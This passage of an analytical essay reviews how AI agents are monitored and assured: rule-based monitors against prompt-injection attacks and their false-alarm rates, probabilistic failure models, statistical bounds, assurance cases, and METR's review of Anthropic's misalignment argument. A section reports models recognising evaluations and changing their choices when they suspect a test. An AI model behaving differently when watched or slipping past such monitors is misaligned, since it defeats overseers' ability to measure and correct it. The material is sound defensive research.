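| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1 percent |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3 percent |
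| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8 percent |

The monitoring software probably did not cause the errors. On STAC, three other monitors flagged the same number of chains as MonPoly, and one of them has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm.

In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, the first alarm came at that call, early enough to stop it if the monitor checked calls before they ran. The remaining 29.9 percent raised no alarm. These figures probably overstate how well the rules detect an attack in progress. The rules flag any action of a risky type, so an early alarm may have come from the user's own task, such as a legitimate payment made before the fraudulent one.

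The problem is clearest in the banking tests, where the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of benign runs, because banking agents are meant to move money. In the travel tests, the rules flagged only 16.5 percent of attacks and 11.1 percent of benign runs.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

The rules were meant to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action. Because approved(a) is always false, ¬◆ approved(a) is always true. The formula therefore reduces to destructive(a), and every destructive action raises an alarm. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have given the same results.

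STAC has more conversation, but users gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. Permission seems to be rare because of how attack benchmarks are designed. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that must get confirmation before changing a record, and users gave permission before such a change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs. Those recordings would suit the rules much better, but they include no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

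None of the attack recordings includes real timestamps either, so they couldn't be used to test rules with time limits, such as one that lets an agent export data only if the owner consented within the last 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own examples instead. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This confirms that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but not that the rule would catch real attacks.

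More informative records help. The AgentDojo recordings include earlier transactions, so Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear in the account's history. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the share of benign banking runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2 to 70 percent. The comparison included only 25 benign runs, but results for other models were in the same direction. The rule depends on an accurate history, so the record has to come from sources that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter.

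ContrAgent got much better results on AgentDojo by using information about each task. It blocked any action whose recipient or other target came from a tool's output instead of the user, unless that target was on a list of legitimate ones. In recordings of GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, this reduced successful attacks from 47.7 to 11.1 percent and stopped only one harmless task. But part of the list came from the benchmark's own record of what each task should do. A company would have to get that information from the user or its business records, and any omission would block legitimate work.

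### How many alarms would be real

Flagging 70 percent of attacks and 29 percent of benign runs may sound tolerable, but successful attacks are probably rare in ordinary use. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / ( pd + (1 − p)f )

where p is the share of runs that are successful attacks, d is the share of those that the monitor flags, and f is the share of benign runs that it flags.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are successful attacks and the rest are benign. At the AgentDojo rates, the monitor flags

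- 100 × 0.701, or about 70 attacks
- 9,900 × 0.293, or about 2,900 benign runs.

Only 70 of about 2,970 alarms, or about 2 percent, are real attacks. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, reviewers spend about 99 hours, or nearly an hour and a half for every attack they find. They also miss the 30 attacks that raise no alarm.

The exact share of alarms that are real is uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from only 123 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 22 to 37.8 percent. About 3 percent of alarms would be real at the low end and about 2 percent at the high end. The share depends far more on the assumed number of attacks. If only one run in 10,000 were a successful attack, there would be over 4,000 false alarms for every real one.

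A lower false-alarm rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. At Tether's rates, the same 10,000 runs would produce 100 real alarms and about 460 false ones, so about 18 percent would be real, assuming every attack is of a kind Tether can trace. For half its alarms to be real, a monitor that catches 70 percent of attacks could flag only about 0.7 percent of benign runs.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically. How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on the response. Cancelling a legitimate payment stops the user's task, while asking the user to confirm the recipient takes a few seconds and provides the approval the rule requires. But users would be asked to confirm in almost a third of ordinary tasks, so careless approval would again be a risk.

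## Estimating an agent's chance of failure from its record

The alarm calculation above used a guess for the share of runs that are successful attacks. Operators who keep records of their agents can replace some guesses like this with estimates.

Exhaustive model checking determines whether an agent can fail. A language-model agent almost always can, even with fixed rules on its tool calls. But this result doesn't distinguish an agent that fails at one task in ten from one that fails at one in a million. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, therefore asks how likely the agent is to fail within a given time or budget.

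### Turning a log into a model

AgentGuard builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example for an agent that repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| States | Where the agent is in its task | Collecting information, trying a fix, fixed, failed |
| Actions | What the agent can choose to do | Search the code, write a fix, run the tests |
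| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is after a given action in a given state | After "run the tests", they pass, fail or time out |
| Rewards or costs | What each transition is worth | +3 for passing a new test, −5 for breaking something that worked |

A discount factor can also make later rewards count for less.

The software sits between the agent and its tools. It logs each tool call as a starting state, an action and a resulting state, all taken from a list the developers wrote. It estimates the probability of each resulting state by counting. If the agent has run the tests 50 times from one state and they passed 20 times, the estimated probability of passing is 20/50, or 0.4. As the log grows, the model checker Storm recalculates the answers to a fixed set of questions, and the system can alert a person if an answer crosses a limit.

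Pmax is the highest probability of eventually reaching success, and Emin is the lowest expected cost of finishing. Koohestani suggests stepping in when Pmax is low and ending the task when Emin is over budget, since a high expected cost may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop.

The paper demonstrates this on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs using 14 tools. The paper reports no measured accuracy for the predicted chances of success, so there is no evidence yet that they match how often the agent succeeds.

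### A worked example

Suppose each attempt at a fix succeeds with probability 0.6, leaves the agent free to try again with probability 0.3, and fails for good with probability 0.1. Let P be the chance of eventual success and N the expected number of attempts. After a repeat, the agent is back where it started, so

P = 0.6 + 0.3P, which gives P = 0.6/0.7, or about 86 percent

N = 1 + 0.3N, which gives N = 1/0.7, or about 1.43

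N is the number of attempts until the task ends in success or permanent failure. Permanent failure has to count as an ending because model checkers normally treat the expected number of attempts to reach success as infinite if the agent might never succeed.

Now suppose the probabilities drift to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Eventual success falls from 86 percent to 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, and the expected number of attempts rises to 2. Permanent failures rise from 14 to 20 percent of tasks. That is a 40 percent increase, matching the increase in attempts, because every attempt carries the same 10 percent risk of permanent failure.

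The "max" and "min" in AgentGuard's questions matter when the agent has a choice. Suppose it can also make a hasty attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.5, leads to another attempt with probability 0.2 and fails permanently with probability 0.3.

| How the agent behaves | Eventual success | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 86% | 1.43 |
| Always hasty | 63% | 1.25 |
| Chooses either at random each time | 73% | 1.33 |

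Pmax is 86 percent and Emin is 1.25 attempts, but no single way of behaving achieves both, and choosing at random achieves neither. Pmax is the probability of success if the agent makes the best choices, so it is odd to rely on it when the concern is that the agent chooses badly. For assurance, I think it is more useful to know the lowest probability of success, or to use a model that includes how often the agent actually makes each choice.

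The probabilities are also uncertain. If 0.6 comes from 24 successes in 40 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.74. Suppose the other 16 attempts were 12 repeats and 4 permanent failures. The agent then succeeded at 24 of its 28 finished tasks, which is again 86 percent, with an interval of about 69 to 94 percent. The drifted figure of 80 percent is well inside that interval. An operator would need roughly 700 finished tasks from before the change and 700 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 86 to 80 percent.

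### Warnings during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, uses a similar model to predict trouble while the agent works. It describes each state by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. The model is a Markov chain, which has no separate actions, so it records how often this agent moves from one state to another, whatever the agent chose to do. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 recorded transitions (about 17 percent) from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on.

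When there are few records, some possible transitions may not appear in them. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible, so that none of these gets a probability of zero. It then calculates, for each state, the chance that the agent will stay safe from then on, and intervenes when that chance drops below a threshold. A higher threshold makes it intervene more often.

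The first tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten code and has no language model. Seven scenarios ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The false-alarm figures come from separate, safe drives.

| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
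| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning is of little use, because at that threshold ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. At a threshold of 0.3, Wang and Wei count all seven scenarios as detected in advance. Four gave between 6 and 16 seconds of warning, which is plenty of time to brake. The other three gave less than a second, and one of them gave only 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to calculate a risk.

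The second set of tests used a household agent driven by the language model GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard could either stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions and let it reconsider.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevents most of the harm but also most of the work. Warning seems a better trade-off, since more than four times as much work gets done, with about one unsafe run for every 3.4 completed tasks, compared with one for every four under the strict stop. But one run in seven was still unsafe with a warning, so a warning alone wouldn't be enough where an unsafe run could start a fire.

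Wang and Wei learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true chance of staying safe, with 95 percent confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. The driving figures are for a version that treats any transition missing from the record as impossible, while the household agent keeps the added counts. Even that guarantee would not settle cases near the threshold. In one of their illustrations, ProbGuard intervenes because the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. With an error of up to 0.1, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96.

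### What a clean record shows

Often the record contains no failures at all. If the true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this to 5 percent:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.01

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 clean runs support a limit of about 1 percent. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs, the operator needs about 30,000 clean runs.

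*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses language models to turn English descriptions into formal engineering models and revise them until a checker finds no errors. All 604 cases eventually passed, which puts an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the failure rate. The paper limits this bound to the mix of prompts and models it tested.

A one percent bound on the failure rate is weak for a busy agent, because at 10,000 tasks a day it allows 100 failures a day. Rare, serious failures are even harder to rule out. Of the 141,006 cybersecurity runs in Anthropic's first review, six involved unauthorised access to real systems. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 99 percent chance of missing all six.

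The calculation also depends on which tasks the agent gets. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure under a stated operational profile, meaning how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose an agent fails at 0.5 percent of routine tasks and 5 percent of unusual ones. If 10 percent of the test tasks are unusual, it fails at just under 1 percent of test tasks overall. If half of the real tasks are unusual, it fails at 2.75 percent of real tasks overall. Anyone who turns such a bound into a confidence score in an assurance case also has to state the mix of tasks.

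The estimate also requires the trials to be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each call to a model as an independent trial, which keeps the arithmetic simple. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and that parts of a system built on the same model can all fail together. The dependence between steps is a reason to count whole runs, each from a fresh start, instead of single steps, but this doesn't help with failures shared by parts built on the same model.

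Repeating the same tasks causes a similar problem. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a cheap model acting as an airline's customer-service agent succeeded 29.6 percent of the time on a single try and completed 8 percent of the tasks on all five tries. If it had a 29.6 percent chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.2 percent of them all five times, so some tasks must be much easier for it than others. If an operator's 300 clean runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the task largely determines the outcome, the bound on the failure rate is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

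The same paper points out that no error message appeared when the agent broke the airline's policy. A record can therefore be clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the operator's checks catch only half of the failures, 300 runs with none detected put an upper bound of about 2 percent on the true failure rate.

### States that hide what matters

A learned model can be wrong even with plenty of data if its states leave out relevant information. The 40 attempts in the earlier example, with 24 successes, 12 repeats and 4 permanent failures, could have come from 24 easy bugs that the agent fixed at the first attempt and 4 hard bugs that each led to three repeats and then a permanent failure. These counts produce the same model as before, which gives an agent that has just failed once an 86 percent chance of eventual success, even though the agent in this record never fixed a bug after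 failing on it once.

The error comes from the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. Adding "has already failed once" to the state would show the difference. Wang and Wei list this as a threat to their results and note that their statistical guarantee does not cover a badly chosen set of states. AgentGuard has the same weakness because its developers also define the states by hand.

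One remedy is to put the relevant history into the state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks how much data an agent has been exposed to and how powerful its tools have become, neither of which goes down during a run. It groups the results into five risk levels, from SAFE to VIOLATED. In 285 recorded runs, an agent at the MILD level had a 13 percent chance of moving to VIOLATED at the next step. This approach suits data leaks, which depend mostly on what the agent has already read, but it wouldn't have distinguished the easy bugs from the hard ones.

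Another way is to take the states from the data. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) made one state for each kind of action, so the agent's state is the last thing it did. This gave between 7 and 43 states per dataset across twelve public datasets. They used features of how a run behaved in each state to predict whether the run would fail, and scored 0.94 on the best dataset. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

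That result is good for sorting runs, but the method is less suited to rare disasters. It simplifies the model by dropping most transitions that occur only once in the whole record, and a catastrophic action may be one of them. By the paper's formula, a 95 percent chance of seeing every transition in a 51-transition model requires about 693 runs if each transition occurs in at least 1 percent of runs, and about 69,000 if some occur in only one run in 10,000.

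### Changes in the model and its work

An agent's record describes the agent as it was when the record was made. Companies often rent their language model from a provider, and Weyns and colleagues warn that parts owned by someone else may change without notice. New tools, instructions and customers can also change the agent's chance of failure.

Cho and colleagues built a single state machine from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it reproduced the step sequences of all four. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. But because the machine was built from all four models' runs, this result doesn't show that it would fit a new model. The result also concerns only which steps can follow which, so a new model could take the same steps and fail twice as often.

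ProbGuard does not update its model during operation. AgentGuard does, but simple counting responds slowly to change. After 1,000 attempts at a 60 percent success rate and 100 more at 40 percent, the overall estimate is still 58 percent. Counting only the latest 100 attempts gives 40 percent, with an interval of about 31 to 50 percent. A shorter window reveals a change sooner but gives a less certain estimate, so the operator has to choose its length based on how quickly the success rate is likely to change.

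### When the agent suspects a test

Most clean records come from tests, and an agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports one pre-deployment test in which, in 96 percent of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

An agent can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of the same model, in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a failure rate measured in those audits for the effect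 of test awareness.

Safety tests may overstate or understate how often an agent fails in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests would have overstated their failure rates. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and right and wrong explanations moved its success rate in opposite directions. Tests could understate the failure rate of a model that correctly guesses what the testers want to see.

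A run of 300 tests without a failure bounds the agent's failure rate in tests, which may differ from its rate in ordinary use. Records from ordinary use avoid this problem if someone checks the outcomes, but the agent has to do 300 real tasks before operators have the same bound. Operators can start with tasks where a failure would do little harm, or have a person approve each action, but either choice makes the early record less like the work that follows.

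## Keeping the assurance case current

A failure rate estimated from an agent's record supports only part of the claim that the agent is safe to use. Proofs, tests and monitors support other parts, and the assurance case combines all this evidence in one argument. It breaks a claim about the world into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and records doubts and the answers to them. When something changes, someone has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

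### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a shape for each kind of statement:

- **Goal** (rectangle): a claim.
- **Strategy** (parallelogram): how the goals below support the goal above.
- **Solution** (circle): a piece of evidence.
- **Context** (rounded rectangle): where or when a claim applies.
- **Assumption** (oval marked "A"): something the argument takes as true without support.

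A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet.

Winikoff suggests that building a case like this for the waste-disposal robot would have led its designers to the right top-level claim, which is about the real floor instead of the robot's view of it. The case might look like this:

| Element | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | When the robot stops, the floor is clean and the robot is holding nothing | Goals 2 and 3 |
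| Context | One room, divided into eight squares, that the robot cleans at night | |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the robot's decisions and the accuracy of its view | |
| Goal 2 | The robot always stops, holding nothing and with a view that shows zero everywhere | The repaired proof, and a search of 3,346,110 cases that found no errors |
| Assumption | The room has a bin that the robot can reach | |
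| Goal 3 | Whenever the robot has a view of a square, the view matches the floor | Goals 4, 5 and 6 |
| Goal 4 | The robot starts with no view of any square | Inspection of the start-up code |
| Goal 5 | The sensor and the gripper work correctly | None yet |
| Goal 6 | Nobody else changes the floor while the robot is working | None yet |

Goal 1 follows from Goals 2 and 3, because if the view shows zero everywhere and the view is right, the floor is clean. But the proof of Goal 2 also relies on Goal 3, because a false view can send the robot into an endless loop. A faulty sensor would therefore undermine both Goals 2 and 3, even though they seem to support Goal 1 independently.

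One doubt about Goal 6 is that a night worker might drop a cup on a square the robot has already sensed. Specialists call such a doubt a defeater. The engineers could answer it by locking the room, with the door's log as evidence. A door sensor could then serve as an assumption monitor. If the door opened, Goal 6 would lose its support, and so would Goals 3, 2 and 1, until someone checked the floor.

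### How much evidence is enough

Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) sets three standards for an assurance case. An independent certifier must be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build. It must be complete, so developers have to list every unjustified assumption and who is responsible for it. It must also be sound, so developers cannot claim that a procedure is fully correct because it passed some tests, or assume without good reason that two components fail independently.

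Jackson mainly objects that certifiers often have to judge software by the process its developers followed. His example is a US-certified radiotherapy machine that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001. He argues that an assurance case should instead contain direct evidence about the particular system. He wants developers to build the case as they design the software, while they can still choose a design that makes the important claims easier to establish.

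The risk can vary within one system, and so can the evidence needed. It is acceptable for a radiotherapy machine to be out of service sometimes, but it must never overdose a patient. For the robot's Goal 5, a few nights of trials might be enough in an office, where a failure leaves some litter behind. If the robot collected radioactive waste, I would want calibration tests and a second sensor of a different type.

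Jackson reports that showing a failure rate below one in a thousand, with 99 percent confidence, takes about 5,000 tests without a failure. If testing has already revealed ten bugs, it takes nearly 20,000 further tests without a failure. Developers who need to make a stronger claim usually have to add a proof or simplify the design.

Winikoff draws on John Rushby's work on monitoring assumptions. Rushby wants the argument itself to be formal, so that the claim follows logically from the system and its stated assumptions. Engineers can do this for the step from Goals 2 and 3 to Goal 1, but not for Goal 5, which depends on tests of a physical gripper. A formal argument would still help them identify exactly what those tests have to establish.

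### Including people and organisations

An assurance case that covers only software can omit the most likely causes of harm. Over 90 percent of the deaths in MacKenzie's count came from faulty interaction between people and computers, and poor interfaces or organisational failings often contributed as much as individual mistakes.

MacKenzie counted accidental deaths in which a computer was a causal factor, and left out those from military systems designed to kill. He chose deaths because they are easier to define than injuries and more likely to be reported. Without the failed missile interception, the share of deaths attributed to software bugs would fall from about 3 percent to 0.2 percent. No accident of that size could substantially change the figure for human-computer interaction.

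Newer data exist but do not update these percentages. *Data Set: Software-Related Fatal Failures* documents 73 fatal accidents from 1978 to 2014 in which software was a crucial contributing factor. Because it leaves out accidents without such a factor, it can't be used to calculate what share of computer-related deaths software causes.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the study behind Jackson's article, recommends treating operators as part of the system. When an operator makes a mistake, investigators should also ask whether the design contributed to it. For the robot, this means adding claims that staff keep the room locked and empty the bins. For a language-model agent whose risky actions need approval, the assurance case needs a claim that reviewers reject harmful requests. Evidence for that claim could come from planting harmful requests among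 the real ones and recording how many the reviewers reject.

### Updating the case for a nuclear inspection robot

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a way to keep a case up to date throughout a system's life. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. A component called the safety wrapper checks commands before they reach the motors:

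| Mode | When it applies | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Radiation is normal | Travels at full speed and accepts operators' commands |
| Caution | Radiation passes a warning level | Continues slowly and ignores operators' commands |
| Emergency retrieval | Radiation passes a critical level | Stops and waits for someone to recover it |

The framework has three phases:

1. **Before deployment**, engineers verify models of the robot and link each result to a claim in a GSN case. They label claims that will need evidence later, name the monitor for each assumption, and estimate the cost of renewing the evidence.
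2. **During operation**, a monitor that detects a false assumption marks the affected claim as reopened and attaches its log. Another kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for a claim and reopens it if the score falls below a limit, such as 0.95.
3. **After a change or repeated alarms**, engineers collect the changes, logs, incident reports and reopened claims. In an impact analysis, they sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then renew the evidence, taking its cost and the claim's importance for safety into account, and update the case and the monitors.

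Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the first phase. They used the FDR4 checker to show that the safety wrapper never deadlocks and is deterministic, so the same events always lead to the same response. Each check covered 209 states. They also wrote assertions about waypoint order, mode and speed changes, and the battery.

A separate model for the probabilistic checker PRISM covers random events such as radiation spikes and has 17 properties to check. Its published settings give each move a 1 percent chance of entering a forbidden zone. A successful mission takes four moves, so the chance of success is at most 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent.

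The team's software, PRISM2GSN, turns these results into an assurance case. When an engineer saves the file of properties, PRISM2GSN runs PRISM and writes a goal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. This saves engineers from copying results by hand, which is slow and error-prone. They still have to link the FDR4 results and add the labels for later phases manually.

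A worn battery shows how the whole framework might work. In the published model, the battery starts at 100 percent and each full-speed move uses 20 points. The robot must abort if it has less than 30 percent before a move. It has 40 percent before the fourth and last move, so it can finish. If wear increases battery use to 25 points per move, the robot has only 25 percent before the fourth move and must abort every full-speed mission one move short.

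A monitor could compare the battery's real use with the model's figure and reopen the claim about completing missions. Engineers would then update the figure, rerun PRISM and find that the claim had failed. The FDR4 proof that the wrapper cannot deadlock would probably remain valid. PRISM2GSN responds to changes in the properties file, but the battery figure is in the model file, so an engineer who changed only the model would apparently have to save the properties again to update the case.

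Automatic updates also preserve mistakes in the specification. One property is supposed to guarantee that a warning-level reading always triggers caution mode. Its formula is

P ≥ 1 [ F (rad = 1 & sw = 1) ]

Here F means "eventually", rad = 1 is a warning-level reading and sw = 1 is caution mode. The formula actually requires every mission to include a moment when both are true. With the published settings, 90 percent of readings are safe, so the chance of finishing with four safe readings and no forbidden zone is (0.99 × 0.9)⁴, or about 63 percent. Those missions have no warning to respond to, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly.

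A better formula would require every warning-level reading to lead to caution mode, but it would fail too, because the PRISM model lets the robot move on and take a new reading before the wrapper reacts. PRISM2GSN copies PRISM's result into the assurance case without checking that the formula matches its English description, so a person still has to test each property using the methods that expose other faulty specifications.

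The generated top-level goal is that the model satisfies the listed properties. By Jackson's standard, the case should start with a higher-level claim, such as "the robot does not enter areas with dangerous radiation". Engineers would then need evidence that the radiation sensor and the map are accurate, which neither FDR4 nor PRISM can provide.

### Changing what the system may do

While a claim is in doubt, someone has to decide whether the system can stay in use. Dynamic certification is a proposal to make that decision repeatedly, instead of approving a finished system once. The certificate lists permitted pairs of uses and contexts, and regulators add or remove pairs as evidence arrives. The inspection robot with the worn battery might lose permission for its full patrol but keep permission for a two-move route, which would leave 50 percent of its charge.

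Testing has three stages. Engineers first use models and controlled settings to look for design faults while the design is still easy to change. They then try the system in real settings under close control and seek out difficult conditions. In the last stage, the system is monitored while it does its ordinary work. If the results are bad, the system can go back a stage. Drug regulators similarly grant limited approval first and wider approval after more studies.

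For example, a delivery drone might have to land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and could collide with a delivery robot below. Regulators could at first permit only routes that avoid the robot's streets, and add others once records showed how often the link fails. This seems more realistic than trying to predict every context. However, the published example is a simplified grid with two machines, so it doesn't show whether regulators could keep up with many systems that change often.

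*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes something similar for software that AI coding agents write. Before the agent starts, a person approves a Verification Contract, which lists what the developers must demonstrate before release and what evidence they need. One requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract breaks this into specific guarantees, such as rejecting expired logins, and requires tests that catch every deliberately broken version of the permission checks. If an incident after release contradicts an assumption about the environment, a new guarantee or an open question is added to the contract.

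Sion and April compared a coding agent's own tests with those of a separate verifier that used the same model but did not see the agent's conversation or tests. The study gave the specification directly to the AI models that wrote the tests and produced no contracts, so its results do not cover updating them. The verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more. On three small services with 46 planted faults, the agent's tests caught 85.1 percent on average and the verifier's caught 95.4 percent. A verifier that never saw the program caught 90.6 percent. A verifier that used another company's model and did read the program caught 85.1 percent, although this may reflect that model's ability more than its independence.

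That supports separating the people or models that build a system from those that gather evidence about it. It doesn't show that contracts improve release decisions, because all the agent's finished programs were correct, so there was no faulty release to stop.

Some regulators already require evidence after deployment. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and keep documentation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices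 throughout their lives is still a non-binding draft.

These expectations are ahead of the research. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Only 14 focused on whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the count measures the amount of work, not its quality. Even so, manufacturers that have to keep their evidence current will find few tested methods for doing it.

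### Objections to assurance cases

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She thinks safety analysis should look for ways the system could cause harm. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and the work became largely a paperwork exercise.

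Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a good case records doubts as well as support, and that someone independent has to check it. Sion and April add that a verifier should not gain from the builder's success, since rewarding a verifier for approvals gives them the same incentive as the builder. These safeguards are useful, but the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, whose work the review criticised. I think a reviewer needs the time and authority to reject a case, as well as formal independence.

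Another problem is that the confidence scores of individual claims don't determine the chance that all of them are true. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a score of 0.95. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95 percent, and in the worst case it is only 50 percent. Claims often share assumptions, as Goals 2 and 3 do in the waste-disposal robot's case, so they may not be independent.

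Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest several mathematical methods for updating such scores, but had not yet applied them to the robot. Sion and April refuse to give an overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. Jackson objects that dependability has no single scale because the consequences of failures differ so much. A falling score could still be a reasonable signal to look at a claim again, but a score is much weaker grounds for deciding that a system is safe. Operators can, however, estimate the probability of a particular failure from records and check it against later results.

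The cost of upkeep is the most practical objection. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review of research on maintaining safety cases, which found the work largely manual, costly and prone to error. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects, so they renew evidence that is still good. If the waste-disposal robot gets a new gripper, for example, Goals 5, 3, 2 and 1 come into doubt. But the proof doesn't depend on a particular gripper, so the engineers only have to test the new one. Recording which claim each piece of evidence supports makes it easier to see what needs renewing.

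Automation reduces the work but can introduce its own errors. In Sion and April's study, the software that ran the tests called some of them incorrectly, so they failed on every program. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers initially counted as invalid. A release rule based on the raw results would have blocked the correct program in 14 of 15 runs. After the researchers corrected the fault, the rule would still have done so in 8. Whoever maintains a case therefore has to check the software that gathers the evidence.

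### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a large argument of this kind about the company's own AI models. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This part has eight main claims, some with sub-claims. One main claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its four sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

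Anthropic had made such an argument before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published that report with an internal review and an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

METR reviewed the misalignment argument again in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought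 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

The reason for agreeing affects how long the case stays current. An argument that depends on a model's limited abilities can stop holding when a more capable model arrives, even if nothing else changes. An argument that depended on reliable safeguards might last longer, but METR did not find the safeguards argument convincing.

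METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

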